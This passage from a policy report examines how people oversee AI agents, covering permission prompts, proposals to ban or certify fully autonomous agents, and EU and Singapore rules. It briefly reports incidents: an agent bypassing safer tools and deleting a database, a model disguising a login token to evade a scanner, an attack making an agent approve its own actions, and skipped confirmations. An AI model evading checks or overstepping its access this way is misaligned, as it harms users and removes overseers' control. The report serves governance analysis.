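A provider facing such a claim can reply that the user approved the action. The user may then become what the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls a "moral crumple zone". *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019) describes how responsibility for an automated system's failure can fall on a human who had only limited control over it. The term comes from the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside, but here the technology and its makers are protected at the expense of the nearest human operator.

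One of Elish's cases is the accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. A valve had stuck open, but a light in the control room suggested that it was closed, because the light showed only that the system had sent the signal to close it. The operators acted on what they saw, and much of the blame fell on them. Another case is the crash of Air France flight 447 in 2009. Ice blocked the speed sensors and the autopilot disconnected, leaving the pilots to handle a confusing situation with little warning. Elish argues that the systems had shaped the mistakes people made in these cases, while public attention settled on the people.

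A permission prompt can put a user in a similar position. Late in a session, Anthropic's paid testers refused only about 5% of clearly dangerous commands. If one click transferred all liability, a user who refused at that rate would bear the loss from the other 95%. Providers would also have a reason to add prompts, because each one would reduce their liability even if nobody read it.

There are good reasons to give clicks some weight. Adults have to honour contracts they sign without reading. If approval counted for nothing, a user could approve an expensive flight, change their mind and blame the agent. Confirmation can also work fairly well when the prompts are few and plainly worded, as they were in Yan's study.

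When a company argues that a user accepted its website's terms by clicking, American courts generally ask whether the terms were reasonably conspicuous and whether the user clearly agreed to them. This approach from contract law could also apply when users approve an agent's actions. A screen that shows "Hotel Central, 14–17 May, €390, no refund" gives the user enough information to notice that the dates are wrong, so a user who approves the booking should normally bear the loss. If a command identifies its target only by a code, the user lacks that information, and their approval shouldn't excuse the provider when the agent chooses the wrong target.

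The number of earlier prompts should also matter, though it would be hard to prove. A provider that knows its users approve nearly every prompt can't convincingly argue that each approval was a considered decision. It could record what the screen displayed and how many other requests the user had answered that day, which would give courts better evidence than the click alone.

When users hand approval to an automated reviewer, they never see the action, so the provider can claim only that they chose this mode, not that they consented to the action. If the provider made the mode the default, users may not have made even that choice. The provider's responsibility then looks stronger than under manual approval, because it supplied both the agent that acted and the reviewer that approved the action.

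## The proposal to forbid fully autonomous agents

Four researchers at Hugging Face, a company that hosts openly available AI models, oppose building fully autonomous agents. In *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed*, Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) argue that the risks to people grow as they give agents more control, and that people should always keep some control themselves. They don't draft a law or suggest who would enforce one.

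### What counts as fully autonomous

Mitchell and colleagues use their own five levels of autonomy, based on how much control the model has over what the program does. The Lisbon examples below were added for this report.

| Level | What the model decides | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Simple processor | Nothing about how the program runs | The program displays the model's summary of hotel reviews |
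| Router | Which of several fixed paths to take | The model sends the request to the flight search or the hotel search |
| Tool call | Which tool to use, and with what inputs | The model picks the flight search and fills in the dates |
| Multi-step agent | Which steps to take, in what order, and when to stop | The model searches, compares and books until it treats the trip as done |
| Fully autonomous agent | All of this, and it writes and runs new code | The model writes a program to use a booking site that none of its tools covers |

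"Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed" defines the top level of autonomy in two ways. Its table includes any agent that creates and executes new code, while its introduction specifies code "beyond predefined constraints". The first definition would cover Claude Code even when a user approves every command, because it writes and runs new code. The second excludes a coding agent in a sandbox it can't escape, and seems closer to the intended meaning.

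Neither definition covers an agent that has a fixed set of tools and charges purchases to a saved card without asking the user. Feng and colleagues rate autonomy by the user's role, and would put that agent at their highest level if its user could only watch. The proposal would therefore permit some of the agents that give users the least control.

### Why the risks might grow

Mitchell and colleagues collected product descriptions, industry surveys, case studies and news articles about agents. They sorted the promised benefits and the risks under 14 values, such as privacy and efficiency, and judged by reasoning rather than measurement how each would change with more autonomy. They expect the risks to grow for all 14 values, and the benefits to grow for only five, including efficiency and helpfulness.

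The main concern is safety. Actions that are harmless by themselves can combine into something harmful, and an agent with wide access can delete files or use a saved payment card just as its user could. At the first four levels, developers control what code the agent can use, so they can block contact with outsiders, for example. An agent that writes its own code might find a way to reach them that nobody thought to block. Misplaced trust makes these risks worse, because people are less likely to question a system that is usually right.

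Some later incidents fit these predictions. The PocketOS agent bypassed safer tools by writing its own request to the hosting company, and an OpenAI model disguised a login token to get it past a scanner. Meanwhile, the industry has moved toward more autonomy. Mitchell and colleagues noted in early 2025 that companies were holding back from agents that buy things by themselves, but Google's payment protocol now supports such purchases.

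If risk rises steadily with autonomy, that justifies caution at every level but doesn't explain why the line should be drawn just below the highest one. The better reason for drawing it there is that an agent able to write any code might override the limits people have set. Mitchell and colleagues also say they find no clear benefit in full autonomy, although in their analysis several benefits increase with autonomy.

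They call for reliable ways to override an agent, clear limits on what it may do, and tests of whether it can get past those limits. They also want developers to label agents by level of autonomy so that users know how much each agent can do on its own.

### Reasons to allow more autonomy

One objection is that autonomy should depend on the stakes. An agent that sorts copies of holiday photos can safely work unsupervised, while one that transfers savings probably shouldn't. Mitchell and colleagues partly agree, since they accept semi-autonomous agents and say the balance of risks and benefits depends on the task and on how people are involved.

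The *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* turns this idea into a scoring system for companies. It rates an agent from 1 to 3 on up to twelve features, such as whether its actions are reversible and how many people they could affect. A 3 on any feature puts the agent in the high-risk tier, where the recommended controls include outside validation but not a ban. An agent with no user involvement also goes into that tier automatically, even if it can only read public web pages, so the system doesn't fully match autonomy to stakes.

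Someone also has to judge the stakes beforehand. The job at PocketOS would have looked low-risk to most people until the agent found the token. The stakes therefore depend at least as much on what an agent can access as on what the user asks it to do.

Another objection is that people supervise badly. The evidence on permission prompts suggests that a company could meet a requirement for human control by adding a button that people press without reading. IAPP's *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs* quotes an expert who warns that too many people treat human oversight as a "panacea". This objection is strong against a rule that a person must approve every action, but weaker against the proposal from Mitchell and colleagues, who mostly want boundaries and a working override.

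Human control can also do harm. If an airline cancels the Lisbon flight at three in the morning and the next flight has one seat left, an agent that must wait for the traveller to wake up may lose the seat. People also make mistakes that software wouldn't, and Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge that mood, hunger, tiredness and prejudice make human decisions inconsistent. And a user with complete control can tell an agent to defraud someone, when it would be better if the agent refused.

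Mitchell and colleagues end with an example in which human judgement clearly helped. By their account, American computers falsely reported in 1980 that more than 2,000 Soviet missiles were on their way, and bomber crews ran to their stations. People discovered the error by comparing different warning systems. A user reading a permission prompt, by contrast, often has only the information that the agent or the harness supplies. Human control is likely to work best when the person can check the facts independently.

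A narrower ban would avoid most of these objections. Developers could agree never to release an agent that can change its own permissions, approve its own actions or disable its stop control. Hardly any task requires these powers, so users would lose little. Researchers demonstrated the risk in Microsoft's Magentic-UI, where an attack got the agent to approve its own actions after they had switched off its protections.

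### Autonomy certificates

Feng and colleagues would cap an agent's autonomy instead of banning the highest level. Their proposed autonomy certificate, a digital document, would set the maximum level at which an agent may run. It would apply to one combination of model, instructions, tools and working environment. The issuer could be a government body such as the UK AI Security Institute, a nonprofit such as the evaluation group METR, or a company.

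To get a certificate for level 3, where the agent consults the user as it works, the developer would give the issuer a working copy of the agent and an "autonomy case", an argument with evidence that the agent behaves at level 3 and no higher. The issuer would then run private tests. If the agent passed, the developer would store the certificate with the agent's other data, where other developers and agents could read it. If it failed, the developer could revise the agent or the case and try again. A new tool or environment could change the agent's behaviour, so the developer would then have to renew the certificate, though small changes might get a quicker review.

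For the tests, Feng and colleagues suggest giving the agent a standby user, either a person or another AI agent, who records the help they give. The evaluator adds help until the agent succeeds. To save money, the evaluator can start at the agent's expected level.

This measures how much help an agent needs, but a cap depends on whether the agent reliably asks when it should. Under a strict reading of "no higher" than level 4, GPT-5.6 Sol would fail because it skipped 7% of required confirmations in OpenAI's tests. To be 95% confident that an agent skips fewer than one in 1,000 required confirmations, an evaluator would need about 3,000 independent test cases with no misses.

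A pause that the harness enforces before every payment is much easier to verify, because an evaluator can inspect the code that triggers it. Certificates would therefore encourage developers to use fixed pauses instead of relying on the model's judgement. Fixed pauses would suit payments better than actions that are hard to define in a rule.

Renewing certificates could become a burden, since companies update their agents often. Certificates would also need to account for settings that users control. A Claude Code user can switch between approving actions and leaving approval to an automated reviewer, which would presumably change the agent's autonomy level. On HubSpot's business platform, customers decide whether their agents need approval, so a certificate for the platform wouldn't show how a particular customer's agent runs.

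Feng and colleagues also make a point that weakens the case for relying on levels. AI companies' safety frameworks often treat a model's ability to complete a certain task by itself, such as earning its own money, as a warning sign. By that standard, a level 5 agent that earns money alone looks more dangerous than a level 4 agent that stops for approval, but Feng and colleagues write that "the risks of both agents are similar" if the user can set the level 4 agent going with one simple approval.

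This is clearly true when the user wants the harmful result, because a fraudster will approve the fraud. With a well-meaning user, it depends on how carefully they read the agent's requests. Their approval would reduce the risk considerably if they were as attentive as the participants in Yan's study, but barely if they were as inattentive as Anthropic's testers late in a session. Feng and colleagues add that an agent with bad goals could gradually persuade an inattentive user to approve riskier actions. A level 4 certificate would be fairly weak evidence of safety unless the issuer also tested how well people handle the agent's requests.

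### Anthropic's case against mandatory approval

Anthropic used its study of agent autonomy to argue against laws that require a person to approve every action. It wrote that such rules would "create friction without necessarily producing safety benefits". It wants regulators to focus on whether people can monitor an agent and intervene.

Part of Anthropic's evidence comes from its own staff. Between August and December 2025, Claude Code's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled, while the average number of times they intervened in a session fell from 5.4 to 3.3. This suggests that people can get better work from an agent while intervening less. But the success rate doesn't measure safety, and Anthropic's employees probably know the agent's weaknesses better than most users do.

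Anthropic's *Trustworthy agents in practice* makes a related argument for letting users review whole plans. It also asks standards bodies to develop shared tests of how reliably agents reveal uncertainty, because companies use their own methods and nobody independently verifies the results. Those tests would also be useful for autonomy certificates.

Anthropic has a commercial interest here because it sells agents that are more valuable when they can work for a long time without stopping. A rule requiring approval of every action would make them less attractive, while the rule Anthropic prefers would probably let it keep its products much as they are. This interest doesn't make its argument wrong, and independent surveys have also found that many people approve actions without close review. But it is a good reason to want evidence from other companies' products.

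The larger problem is that a person could be "in a position" to intervene but have little chance of doing so in time. PocketOS's founder could in principle have stopped the agent, but not within the nine seconds it took to delete the database. Regulators would need measurable criteria, such as how quickly an agent stops when told to, whether its subagents also stop, and whether users learn of a harmful action in time to reverse it.

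### What governments require

Neither the EU nor Singapore has adopted a general ban on full autonomy. The EU's AI Act comes closer to Anthropic's preferred approach, at least for uses it treats as high-risk. Developers must design high-risk systems to allow human oversight, according to the European Commission's *Article 14* page. The people overseeing them should be able to understand what the system can and can't do and interpret its output correctly, according to *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025). The text of the article, reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, also requires that they can disregard or reverse the output and interrupt the system with a stop button or similar means, but none of these duties requires them to approve each action beforehand.

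The requirements don't apply yet because the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them in July. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems in listed fields, such as employment and education, and 2 August 2028 for systems inside regulated products. The stand-alone systems would otherwise have had to comply from 2 August 2026, according to the National Law Review.

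General-purpose agents fit the Act badly. According to ARC, the Act's scope doesn't take agents into account because the EU adopted it before they became common. This is a little too strong, since an agent that screens job applicants could still count as high-risk. But high-risk status depends largely on what a system is for, and a general-purpose agent is meant for almost any task. Someone might ask the same agent to book a trip and then rank job applicants. Only the second task is in a high-risk field, but the developer would have to decide in advance whether to build in the required oversight or try to prevent that use.

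Article 14 also requires providers to enable the people overseeing a system to remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output. *Automation bias in the AI Act*, a legal analysis, finds that this duty will be difficult to enforce and that the Act, by focusing on providers, doesn't adequately address how design and working conditions cause the bias. Awareness may not help much, since the developers in Wu and colleagues' survey who knew of the risks didn't review actions more closely.

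Singapore's guidance is more specific about agents. The country's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) launched its *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* on 22 January 2026 and revised it in May. Conventus Law calls it the first governance framework in the world designed specifically for agentic AI. The framework sets out good practice for organisations that deploy agents, but it isn't a law and gives private users little direct protection.

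IMDA considers continuous oversight of everything agents do "impractical at scale". It recommends human approval for high-stakes and irreversible actions, and for unusual behaviour, such as choosing a delivery route twice as long as normal. Users could add their own limits, such as requiring approval for purchases above a certain amount. Approval requests should be short and make the risk clear, and for the riskiest actions the organisation could require a written reason before the person approves or refuses. In one of its case studies, Tencent's coding agent CodeBuddy explains complicated commands in plain language and can ask for approval again if a command looks suspicious, even if that type of command was approved before.

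The framework also recommends that organisations deny an action by default when the person who should approve it is unreachable. However, according to the AI Agent Index's *ChatGPT Agent* entry, ChatGPT agent can ask the user for feedback and, in some cases, continue without it. This would be a bad rule for payments, though it is convenient for minor choices such as a font.

IMDA suggests tracking how often people reject or change an agent's actions, and how quickly they respond, to find out whether they are approving without thinking. Both figures are useful but ambiguous, for the same reason as Claude Code's 97% approval rate. An organisation would learn more by inserting harmless test requests that look dangerous and recording who approves them, much as Anthropic's research vendor did. The tests would have to be rare, because frequent ones would add to reviewers' fatigue.

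### What developers disclose about control

Any of these approaches would require reliable information about how agents behave, but developers publish little of it. The best survey is the AI Agent Index, which covers 30 agents. At the end of 2025, 20 of them had a documented way for users to pause or stop them.

Staufer and colleagues also found that three command-line agents require approval for sensitive operations such as editing files and running commands, while four browser agents require it only for high-risk steps such as logging in and paying. Five agents offer a watch mode. With another five, the user can't easily step in until the agent has finished. On some business platforms, customers can't stop one agent without stopping all of them, which could discourage them from stopping one that is misbehaving.

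Monitoring varies just as much. Ten agents show a detailed record of their actions, while six others show only a summary of their reasoning. For many business agents, the researchers couldn't tell from public information whether customers can monitor individual runs.

Public information is scarcest on safety, testing and social impact, the topics an outside evaluator would most need to know about. The index has eight entries per agent on these topics, 240 in total, and the researchers found nothing public for 135 of them. The share missing was 44% for chat agents, 60% for browser agents and 66% for business agents. Developers thus disclose less about browser agents than about chat agents, although browser agents usually work with less user involvement. Twenty-five of the 30 agents had no published results from internal safety tests, and only three had documented testing by outsiders.

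A missing document doesn't prove that a control or test is missing. The researchers gave companies four weeks to correct the entries, but only four companies offered substantive comments. Some entries are now out of date because Claude Code has changed its default mode and OpenAI has released dots.

Only four agents had a safety report about the agent itself: ChatGPT agent, Codex, Claude Code and Google's Gemini 2.5 Computer Use. Reports on the underlying model are a poor substitute, because the same model can be fairly safe with read-only tools and dangerous with a company's passwords. Staufer and colleagues conclude that voluntary reporting is insufficient and that governments may need to require disclosure. Requiring disclosure would be a modest first step compared with a ban or a certificate, and it would let outsiders check a company's claims about user approval and stopping the agent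 before anyone relies on them.
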